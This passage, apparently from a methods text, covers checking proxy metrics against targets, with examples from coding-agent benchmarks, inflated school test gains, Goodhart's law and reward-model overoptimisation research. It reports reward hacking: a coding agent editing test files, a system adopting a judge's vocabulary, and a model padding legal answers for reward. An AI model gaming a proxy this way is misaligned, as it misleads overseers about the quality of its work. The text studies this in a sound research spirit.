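Holding out task families removes one source of shared error, but the company still has many choices to make, and someone who has seen the results could use any of them to influence the conclusion. The company should therefore write down at least six decisions before anyone runs an agent on the held-out tasks.

| What to fix | Error it blocks |
| --- | --- |
| Families: which repositories go into the held-out set | Picking repositories on which the proxy already looked good |
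| Inclusion rule: which of their tasks count | Calling a task "broken" because a favoured agent failed it |
| Judges: who grades, and what they may see | Replacing a strict reviewer, or letting the proxy score influence the grades |
| Scoring: what counts as fit to use, and how to treat timeouts and repeated attempts | Turning near misses into passes |
| Margin: how large a gap counts as divergence | Deciding that whatever gap appeared is small, or large |
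| Analysis: the statistic, the standard error and the treatment of missing grades | Reporting the most convenient of several analyses |

With only two defensible options for each of the six items, there are 64 versions of the study, and a team that tries several will probably find one whose result it likes.

People seem to forget the margin most often, perhaps because it isn't needed to compute anything. Suppose agent B beats agent A by 12 points on the proxy and by 5 on the held-out families. The gap is 7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 13. If the company had decided that a gap of more than 5 points matters, the result is inconclusive, because the interval includes gaps on both sides of 5. Without a margin, the proxy's defenders can call 7 points tolerable while its critics point out that the interval excludes zero.

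Sometimes a written plan can't be followed, for example because a repository's tests no longer run. The company can then report the results both with and without the change to the plan.

### How a held-out set wears out

Even private tasks lose their independence if people use the scores to make decisions. Suppose the engineers have graded 500 held-out submissions, half of them good. A developer wants a rule that predicts their verdicts, and can ask how many verdicts any proposed rule gets right. The developer writes 101 rules that each flip a coin for every submission, reverses the answers of any rule that scores below 50 per cent, and takes the majority vote of all 101. That vote will be right on about 64 per cent of those 500 submissions, but on only 50 per cent of new ones.

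The developer saw only the 101 scores, not the individual verdicts. Just publishing the best of the 101 rules, as developers did with model versions on the leaderboard, would have produced a score of about 56 per cent. Combining many small lucky gains inflates the score much more. Real tuning is less extreme, but a team that keeps every change that raises the held-out score is doing something similar.

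In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to keep held-out data useful for longer under repeated testing. The analyst submits each proposed rule to a program, which scores it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the held-out set needs replacing. The coin-flip rules would score near 50 per cent on both sets, so the developer would mostly get training scores back, and the vote would fit chance patterns in the training data instead of the held-out data.

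The guarantee depends on having many independent draws. Twenty held-out families are only twenty draws from the population of families, however many tasks they contain, and the noise needed to protect so few would hide most differences between agents. The company would do better to limit how often it checks the held-out results, for instance to once per release, and to retire each family after a fixed number of checks. It can then publish the retired tasks so that others can inspect them for faults.

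Some current AI evaluations hold out whole sources. SWE-bench Pro, whose public tasks OpenAI audited, is divided by repository. Eleven repositories are public, twelve are hidden, and eighteen contain private code from commercial companies. This split protects against an agent that already knows a particular public project. It protects less against the faults OpenAI traced to how people build such benchmarks. Hidden repositories could have those faults too, so in that respect all 41 repositories belong to one task family.

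### School tests and their audits

Schools have the longest record of this kind of check. American states test nearly all their pupils each year, and many have used the results to reward and punish schools. The federal government sponsors a separate test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which is given to a sample of pupils in each state. A national panel decides what NAEP covers, teachers don't administer it to their own classes, and schools face no consequences if their pupils do badly. If pupils have become better at reading, and not just at taking the state's test, their scores should rise on both tests.

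New questions alone don't provide this check. In the 1990s Texas wrote a new version of the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) every year and released the old one. But each version closely resembled the last in content, terminology and types of question, so last year's test was good practice for this year's. Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, told Education Week (2008) that scores can become inflated whenever the content, format, style or scoring is predictable. He added that matching the test closely to the curriculum does not prevent inflation, because teachers may still neglect untested material that people assume the scores cover.

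His main example was Kentucky. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* (RAND, 1998), Koretz and Barron examined how much of the state's large gains reflected real learning. The state test was meant to measure much the same skills as NAEP. According to Education Week (2008), fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP.

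The audit can have problems too. From 1994 to 1998, Kentucky's NAEP reading average rose from 211.6 to 217.5, a statistically significant gain of 5.9 points with a standard error of 2.1. But as Wise pointed out, the average left out a growing share of pupils with disabilities or limited English, and total exclusions rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent. If the additional 5 per cent would have scored 40 points below the rest, leaving them out added about 2 points. The remaining gain of 3.8 would no longer be significant. (All fourth-graders took the state test in 1998, so Wise could use it to study the missing pupils. The proxy helped to repair the target measure.)

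*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texas fourth-graders in 1994 with those in 1998. On NAEP, reading scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. On TAAS, the gains ranged from 0.31 for white pupils to 0.49. In 1998 the reading gap between white and black pupils was one standard deviation on NAEP and had widened slightly, while on TAAS it was about half as large and had narrowed substantially.

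Klein and colleagues thought narrow test preparation was a plausible cause, but they had not observed it, and several other explanations need checking:

- Pupils may not try hard on NAEP, since nothing depends on it. That lowers the level of the scores, but it affects the gain only if effort changed between 1994 and 1998.
- Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities over time and held more pupils back. Both would have raised the NAEP average, so they can't explain why NAEP rose less.
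- Some pupils had reached the top of the TAAS scale. This could narrow the gap between groups artificially, but it would also make the TAAS gains too small.
- For mathematics, the NAEP gains covered 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS gains 1994 to 1998, so part of the difference could be timing. The reading comparison doesn't have this problem.

The most serious alternative explanation is that the tests had different targets. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that larger gains on a test that follows the state's own curriculum are unsurprising. This is a fair point if the question is whether Texas pupils learned the Texas curriculum, but it is less persuasive if the claim is that they read better. Klein and colleagues questioned how different reading could be in Texas.

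Klein and colleagues had become suspicious because of results from about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who had taken TAAS and three other tests. Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics correlated at 0.46 with another mathematics test. The correlation between school averages should have been higher, because averaging removes noise, but it was 0.02. The correlation between the two science tests did rise, from 0.57 among pupils to 0.88 between schools. This pattern would be expected if some schools prepared their pupils for TAAS much more than others. But a correlation of zero from 20 schools has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.44, and the schools were not a representative sample. Schools in the sample with more poor pupils also did not have lower TAAS mathematics scores, although across all Texas schools they did, according to Education Next. Klein and colleagues were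 reluctant to draw conclusions from the 20 schools.

The episode also shows why analysts should fix their choices in advance. In the same year, another RAND team had praised Texas's progress on NAEP. It used all seven NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996 and adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, whereas Klein and colleagues used a different selection of tests, including those from 1998, without the adjustment. A prior plan would have removed any suspicion that either team chose its method after seeing the results, though it would not have settled which method was better. The dispute mostly concerns whether Texas improved faster than other states, and it does not affect the much larger difference between the gains on the two tests within Texas.

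Real learning may carry over only partly from one test to another, so a modest difference in gains proves little. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, concluded that comparing overall trends is useful only when the difference is very large. They recommended identifying which skills improved and comparing those with the conclusions people want to draw. For the coding company, this would mean checking whether the agents improved only on, say, tasks that quote an error message.

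*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) puts the Kentucky and Texas results in proportion by comparing state tests with NAEP from 2009 to 2024. It found that state tests overstated NAEP gains by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. In the earlier Texas results, the figure was about 0.09 for white pupils' reading and higher for other groups. The true two-year changes on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.74 to 0.83, but the measured changes were noisy, with signal shares of 0.45 for NAEP and 0.49 to 0.61 for the state tests. By Spearman's formula, an analyst who simply correlated the measured changes would get about 0.39 and might conclude that the tests were only weakly related.

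NAEP's measured change over two years is so noisy that reardon and colleagues could sometimes predict the true change in NAEP better from the state test, after correcting for the average bias and shrinking the estimate towards the mean. An inflated proxy can therefore be more informative than an independent audit that is too small.

They also had to exclude states that had changed their tests. An analyst could search hardest for changes where the results looked wrong, so they mixed the trends that differed most from NAEP with others that differed little, and examined the documents without knowing which were which. The few test changes they found were all in the trends with large discrepancies.

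School testing also shows why the company can't rely on a check done before the proxy had consequences. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) says that validity evidence from low-stakes testing does not adequately support using the same tests to hold schools accountable.

### A different target, or different preparation

The coding company faces the same objection as the Texas study. If it holds out a repository of medical device software and an agent does badly there, the proxy may still predict performance very well on the web applications that make up most of the company's work. The held-out families have to be a sample of the work the claim covers, and the company should write down why each one belongs before it sees any scores.

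An agent may also do badly on one task family because it has had less preparation for it than for another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) measured how much this matters in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving every model the same extra training on each benchmark's practice data, which produced 1,464 separately trained models. They compared rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

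After the extra training, the average correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then ranked about 87 per cent of pairs of models the same way, up from 76 per cent. Agreement improved for 95 per cent of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A test of whether two sentences mean the same thing had looked like an outlier, but its average correlation with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.73. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.56 before the extra training, compared with 0.82 afterwards. An evaluator who had used one of them as a held-out family for the other might have reported a divergence that was mostly due to differences in how the models had been prepared.

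The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. After the extra training, a single dimension accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in scores, and it closely followed the computing power used in the models' original training. Much of the agreement therefore comes from larger models beating smaller ones at everything. Companies usually choose among a few agents of similar strength, where agreement could be a good deal lower because a restricted range lowers correlations. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple-choice, and Zhang and colleagues excluded six on which the extra training went wrong, for instance because too many models failed to improve.

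Higher agreement also does not establish that the rankings are right. All the models were trained with the same settings, which may suit some models better than others. That would raise those models' scores on every benchmark, so the benchmarks would share the error.

Whether to prepare all agents equally depends on the target. If the company will use an agent as delivered, the relevant measure is its performance without preparation, which extra training would change. If the company will adapt whichever agent it buys, it should adapt all of them before comparing. Outsiders often can't train a commercial model, but the company could give every agent the same ten solved tasks from each held-out repository and score only the remaining tasks.

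### Reference systems as anchors

A new family may just be harder, in which case every agent's score falls and the drop is not evidence of divergence. To separate difficulty from divergence, the company can test a reference on both sets of tasks. A good reference is one that nobody could have tuned to the proxy, such as an agent frozen before the proxy existed or a few human engineers.

Suppose the company's agent scores 80 per cent on the proxy tasks and 62 per cent on the held-out ones, while the frozen agent scores 70 and 58. The difference in difficulty accounts for 12 points of the company agent's 18-point gap, and the remaining 6 may be due to tuning. Klein and colleagues similarly used the rest of the country to estimate how much NAEP scores would have risen without the Texas testing system.

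The subtraction assumes that a harder family lowers both agents' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if they start from different levels. If the agent falls from 90 to 80 per cent and the reference falls from 60 to 50, both lose 10 points, so there seems to be no divergence. But the agent's failures have doubled, while the reference's have risen by only a quarter. The company should choose the scale beforehand and, if it can, use several references, including one that scores about as well as the agent on the proxy tasks.

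Reference tasks have a more limited use. Texas put unscored, unpublished questions into each year's test to keep the difficulty comparable from year to year. Those questions had the same style as the rest, so pupils who had practised the style would do better on them too, and the comparison between years would still include the inflation. A reference system can fail in the same way if its developers trained it on the proxy's family, so the company needs to know the system's training history as well as its scores.

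## Tracking proxy and target as optimisation increases

So far, the company has checked its tests only on code that its agents were already writing. Once the tests look good enough, the company will use them to get better code. It might have an agent write many solutions to each task and keep the one with the highest test score, or train the agent to score higher. Both methods favour code that scores well, even if it does so because of errors in the tests.

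### What selection does to shared error

In best-of-$n$ selection, a model produces $n$ outputs for a task and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 27 is on average 2 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the effect of selecting these outputs at the two companies where the correlation between tests and grades is 0.569.

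| Average rise in the chosen outputs | Sound-proxy case | Shared-error case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grades, in standard deviations of the grades | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Fitness, in standard deviations of fitness | 1.61 | 0.89 |
| Engineers' errors, in standard deviations of fitness | 0 | 0.72 |

Grades rise by $2r$ and fitness by $2\rho\sqrt{R_P}$. Half of the variance in the grades is error, so one standard deviation of the grades equals 1.41 standard deviations of fitness, and the grades rise by 1.61 standard deviations of fitness. Better code accounts for all of this rise at the company with the sound proxy. At the other company, it accounts for 0.89, and the engineers' errors account for the remaining 0.72.

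Before selection, those errors cancelled out in the average grade. But selecting outputs that the tests overrate also selects outputs that the engineers overrate, if the engineers share those errors, and the company will mistake the higher average grade for an improvement. Selecting more strictly doesn't expose the problem, because when scores are normally distributed, the average grade rises along the same straight line at both companies.

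### Regression, weakening and decline

Even with a sound proxy, fitness rises less than the test score, because some of the high scores were luck. This is regression to the mean, and an analyst can predict it from the baseline, meaning outputs that nobody has selected or trained for a high score:

$$\text{expected change in }T=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,T)}{\sigma_P^2}\times\text{change in }P.$$

The fraction is the attenuation factor from the diet studies. For the sound proxy, it predicts a rise of 0.80 standard deviations in fitness for each standard deviation of test score. Fitness, the target, can fall short of this prediction either because the relation weakens, so that further gains in test score bring less and less fitness, or because fitness falls while the test score keeps rising. The last two columns below are invented examples of these patterns.

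| Outputs per task | Rise in test score | Fitness, regression only | Fitness, weakening relation | Fitness, real decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.89 | 1.45 | 0.75 |

If there is only regression to the mean, the company should expect less improvement than the scores suggest, but the output with the highest score is still the best choice. If the relation weakens, more selection still helps, though perhaps not enough to justify generating more outputs. In the last column, the company should go back to choosing from 16 outputs. It would miss this if it compared only single outputs with the highest-scoring of 64, since fitness would still appear to have risen by 0.75.

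Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes disagreement between a proxy and its target from a decline in the target. A constant gap between the two, however large, never makes selecting on the proxy lower the target. Wahi also warns against expecting one typical curve. Depending on the proxy's errors, the target may keep improving, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and later recover.

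### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people try to use them for control. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

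Regressional Goodhart is regression to the mean, and it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Garrabrant has pointed out that a second proxy still gives an accurate expectation of the true value if its error is independent of the first one's, so people can optimise with the first proxy and forecast with the second. The engineers' grades forecast the true value accurately at the company with the sound proxy, but they overstate the gain by 0.72 at the other company.

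In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes cases outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. Among ordinary submissions, code that handles more unusual inputs may well be better code, but after heavy optimisation, the agent might write hundreds of special cases that nobody can maintain. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

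Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Wahi reports what seems to be an example from a production system. A revised prompt raised the rate at which a model judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, because the system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Adopting that vocabulary does not improve an explanation, even if good explanations use it more often.

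In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with other aims manipulates the proxy, as when a coding agent edits the test files. The company can predict regression to the mean from its baseline, but for the other three mechanisms it has to measure outputs produced under optimisation.

### Rare, large errors

Regression to the mean is this predictable only if very large errors are rare enough. Suppose the tests are the sound proxy, except that a fault in the test harness gives one submission in 1,000 a perfect score regardless of its code, and no other submission scores as high.

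| Outputs per task | Chance that a faulty score wins | Average rise in fitness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.83 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

With 10,000 outputs per task, choosing by score works no better for the company than picking one at random. A baseline check would probably not have revealed the problem, because a sample of 200 submissions has an 82 per cent chance of containing no faulty scores.

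*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the proxy as the target plus an unrelated error. It proves that the effect of selecting harder on the proxy depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the target and error are both normally distributed, the average target value keeps rising with harder selection. If the target is bounded and the error is exponential, the average levels off, which the paper calls weak Goodhart. If the error instead follows a power law, under which huge errors are much more common, the average rises and then drops, which the paper calls strong Goodhart.

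El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on selection when errors follow a power law. If the proxy and the target correlate at 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because the rule drops a factor that depends on how heavy the tail is. That factor is about 2.2 for the distribution used in their own illustrations.

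*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, with distance usually measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. If the reward model's errors have light tails, loosening the penalty lets the best-trained models achieve arbitrarily high real value. If the errors have heavy tails, some models can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, so heavy tails may not explain the failures already observed.

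The assumption that the error is unrelated to the target is also hard to believe under strong optimisation, when outputs no longer resemble the ones used to check the proxy. If the assumption fails, stricter selection can lower the average target value indefinitely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show this by constructing a case in which the largest errors occur where the target value is worst.

### Reward models and a synthetic gold standard

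Researchers had often seen reward models fail under optimisation, but few had measured the process carefully because doing so takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they defined as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used those pairs to train and validate smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised against each proxy, either by best-of-$n$ selection or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

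The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, where it still fitted well. This is much better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact.

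Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The curve is flat near the peak, so going 80 per cent of the distance gives 96 per cent of the gain. The KL divergence is about $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so with invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, reaching the peak would take about 1,400 outputs per prompt, but about 150 would give 96 per cent of the gain. If the company's curve has a similar shape, the company loses little by stopping before the peak.

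Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a given gold score, which makes KL a poor scale for comparing them. The two methods' curves were more alike when plotted against the proxy score. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues suspected this depended on their settings.

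"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy that has learned to associate length with quality keeps favouring longer answers past the point where length helps. Regression to the mean with independent, normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. The paper does not test the extremal explanation separately. It considers adversarial Goodhart unlikely in the models of 2022, but warns that the curves might break down for systems able to manipulate the proxy.

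A synthetic gold model can't show what happens when the target measure is wrong. The gold score is the target by definition, so $R_M$ is 1 and the target measure has no error that the proxy could share. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because human labels can differ from what people want. In an earlier experiment, for example, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The gold and proxy models were also built on the same architecture. If both overrate long answers, the gold score would keep rising after the answers had become too long and people's satisfaction had started to fall.

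### Ensembles with errors in common

One response is to train a second reward model on different data as a check. In 2022 Bai and colleagues split their preference data in two and trained a reward model on each part. They used one to train the language model and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that both reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data (the general text a model learns from first), so the gap may understate the divergence between proxy and target.

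To test how much pretraining matters, one study pretrained five small language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each on the same preference data. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when one of them picked the best of $n$ outputs, reward models with the same pretraining seed rated its picks significantly higher than reward models with different seeds did. Selection exposed errors that reward models with the same seed shared, which could not be seen in the accuracy figures.

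The choice of judge made a similar difference. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the optimised models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse. PaLM 2 isn't a perfect judge, but we would expect this result if the larger reward model shared errors with the proxies.

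They also tried averaging five reward models. For the largest proxies on a summarisation task, readers can compare how often the chosen summary beat one from the unoptimised model:

| Proxy | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The judge here was the larger reward model trained on the same data. PaLM 2's judgments also favoured the ensemble with different seeds on this task, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on a dialogue task.

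Even the more varied ensemble failed where all its members made the same mistake. In the dialogue task, about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists, compared with around 50 per cent of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, while those in a task that rewarded factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. A developer relying on disagreement within the ensemble as a warning would have seen little. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later attempts to reduce the computing resources ensembles need or make them more varied, for instance by averaging the parameters of several reward models or giving one model specialised parts.

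### How much optimisation the data support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that with $D$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log D,K)}$. In their model, $D$ comparisons involve at most $2D$ answers and give no information about any others. Even a perfect learner therefore can't expect to do better than the best of $2D$ answers, and the best of $2D$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\log 2D}$ standard deviations above the mean.

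Adding data raises that ceiling slowly. In the simplest version of the model, where every answer suits every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 per cent. The formula also implies that $K$ should grow with $\log D$. For best-of-$n$, twice as many comparisons would justify at most about twice as many outputs per prompt.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold gain at any $n$ up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log D}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt D$ and 57.1 per cent for $D$. But $\log D$ without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log D}$ when the labels were noisy. The evidence is therefore stronger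 for gains growing slowly with $D$ than for the exact formula.

They used the gold score to find the best $n$ and reported the gain on the same prompts, which slightly inflates the gain. A company can't find its own peak this way without a sound target measure. The target was again a model's score, and they left tests with human preferences to future work.

### Legal questions with known answers

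Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on a proxy reward that depended only on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the response. Their target measure used the known answers to 320 held-out yes-or-no legal questions, so its source of error differed from the proxy's.

The reward climbed throughout training, but accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent. Most responses no longer contained an answer, and the share with one in the required format fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, up from 55.6 per cent. That increase is based on about 35 answers and could easily be due to chance.

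The decline was at least partly caused by a length limit. Responses could be no longer than 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words. The model wrote up to the limit, which cut off the answer because the instructions said to put it last. The decline is real for anyone who wanted an answer within that limit, but it does not show that the model had become worse at legal reasoning. Sahoo and Shenk say that a rerun with a higher limit would show whether the model had learned to avoid answering.

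They had also designed a score to detect this kind of failure, but built it from the same three features as the reward. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, whether right or wrong, so the score gave almost no information about correctness. They conclude that such diagnostics must be structurally independent of the proxy.

The decline began early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent between training steps 15 and 45 of 476. The difference is only 14 answers in a single training run, but it suggests that a study should include some low levels of optimisation.

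### A full study

Suppose the company wants to know how far it can take best-of-$n$ selection with its tests. A full study would have six steps:

1. Before generating any outputs, the company writes down the levels of optimisation, here $n=1$, 4, 16 and 64, together with the held-out task families, the analysis and the size of shortfall that would matter. For a study of training, the levels would be fixed numbers of training steps in several separate runs.
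2. It draws 200 tasks from the held-out families and has the agent write fresh outputs for each level, so that one lucky output can't win at several levels.
3. At $n=1$, it keeps three outputs per task, chosen at random, to estimate the baseline slope of grades on test scores. The slope has to come from comparing outputs for the same task. Easy tasks tend to get high test scores and high grades whichever output the company picks, but best-of-$n$ never chooses between tasks.
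4. It runs a second test suite, which played no part in the selection, on all the chosen outputs. If the tests have a signal share of 0.8, the second suite should show about 80 per cent of the original gain. The rest was luck in the particular tests.
5. Two engineers grade each output separately, without seeing the test scores or knowing the level. They work from the customers' original requests, not from the specification that the test writers used. The company checks their agreement at every level, since heavily optimised code may be harder to judge.
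6. At each level above $n=1$, the company compares the rise in the average grade with the rise in test score multiplied by the baseline slope.

For the sound proxy, fitness is predicted to rise by 1.89 standard deviations at $n=64$. With normal scores, and before allowing for task families, the shortfall from this prediction has a standard error of about 0.13, so the company could detect a shortfall of about a seventh of the predicted rise. The study needs 2,400 grades, or 800 hours of reading at twenty minutes each. Most of the uncertainty comes from the baseline slope, and the company can reduce it by grading more baseline outputs, especially ones with very high or very low test scores. Selecting outputs this way doesn't bias the slope if the relation is linear.

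If the second test suite shows much less than 80 per cent of the gain, the selected outputs are exploiting particular tests, and the company can replace those tests. If the second suite rises as expected but the grades rise less than predicted, tests of this kind are missing something that matters more as optimisation increases, and writing more of them won't help. If the grades rise as predicted, the relation has held up to $n=64$, though it could still fail beyond that, as it does with the faulty harness.

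If the company's engineers shared the tests' errors, the grades would still rise as predicted at every level of optimisation, because the baseline slope would already include the shared error.

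## What can be inferred when independence is incomplete

If the company suspects that its engineers share the tests' errors, it can compare their grades with another measure, such as how often the code breaks in the product. But that measure has errors too, since colleagues may quietly repair bad code, and checking it would take yet another measure. The credibility of every target measure depends on other measures, so the checking continues forever, goes in a circle, or stops at a measure that nobody has checked.

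### Thermometers without a trusted thermometer

Physicists once had this problem with temperature. Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, examines how they tested thermometers before they had one they could trust. A thermometer shows the height of a liquid, and turning the height into a temperature requires a law that relates the two. Testing that law requires already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that relies on a law.

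The choice of liquid made a large difference. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, when a mercury thermometer showed 50°C, an alcohol one showed 44°C and a water one 26°C. All three agreed at 0°C and 100°C only because their makers had set the scales to match at those points, so that agreement was no evidence that any of them was right in between.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault looked for the type of thermometer whose readings changed least when he varied its construction. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. The disagreement counts against mercury, because two readings that far apart can't both be right. But the agreement among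 air thermometers doesn't establish that they were right, because they all relied on air expanding evenly with temperature. If it didn't, they could all have been wrong by about the same amount.

Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of pottery kilns, which were too hot for ordinary thermometers, by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air. NYU's notes quote Chang's view that each of these standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. That agreement was still some evidence that they were accurate, because the methods relied on different laws, which would have had to fail in matching ways to produce the same wrong temperature.

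### How much agreement is worth

How strongly agreement supports a proxy depends on how often an unsound proxy would also agree. Suppose the company counts a proxy as agreeing with the target measure when their correlation exceeds a threshold set in advance. Suppose also that a sound proxy would agree in 90 per cent of such checks and an unsound one in 20 per cent. Agreement then favours soundness by $0.9/0.2=4.5$ to 1. If the company initially thought the proxy was equally likely to be sound or unsound, it should now be 82 per cent confident that the proxy is sound.

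Now suppose shared error forces agreement in 60 per cent of checks, whatever the quality of the proxy. A sound proxy agrees in $0.6+0.4\times0.9=96$ per cent of checks and an unsound one in $0.6+0.4\times0.2=68$ per cent. Agreement is only 1.4 times as likely with a sound proxy as with an unsound one, so the company's confidence should rise to just 59 per cent. The last row of the table shows the effect of noise when coin flips replace the results of half the checks.

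| | Sound proxy agrees | Unsound proxy agrees | Agreement favours soundness by | Disagreement favours unsoundness by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate errors, little noise | 90% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Shared error | 96% | 68% | 1.4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Noisy target measure | 70% | 35% | 2 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

When shared error forces the proxy and the target measure to agree, it removes the same fraction of disagreements for sound and unsound proxies, so the disagreements that remain are just as informative. A company that suspects this kind of error should therefore give agreement much less weight but take disagreement as seriously as before. If it suspects noise, it should give both less weight.

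Repeating the check may not help. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that one shared error forces agreement in every check the company runs, and a 40 per cent chance that it affects none of them. One agreement favours soundness by 1.41 to 1, two in total by 1.50 to 1, and three by 1.48 to 1. The third agreement slightly lowers the company's confidence because even a sound proxy fails one in ten of the checks that the error doesn't affect, so an unbroken run of agreement suggests that the error is forcing it.

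### Exceptions to the variety-of-evidence thesis

According to what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than less diverse evidence does, other things being equal. Most scientists would probably agree with this thesis, but it has exceptions.

The best-known exceptions come from Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, whose model also appears in their 2003 book. In a simplified version, an instrument is reliable with probability $r$ and then always reports correctly whether the hypothesis is true. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability $a$ regardless of the truth. Two positive reports from the same instrument favour the hypothesis by

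$$1+\frac{r}{a^2(1-r)}\ \text{to}\ 1,$$

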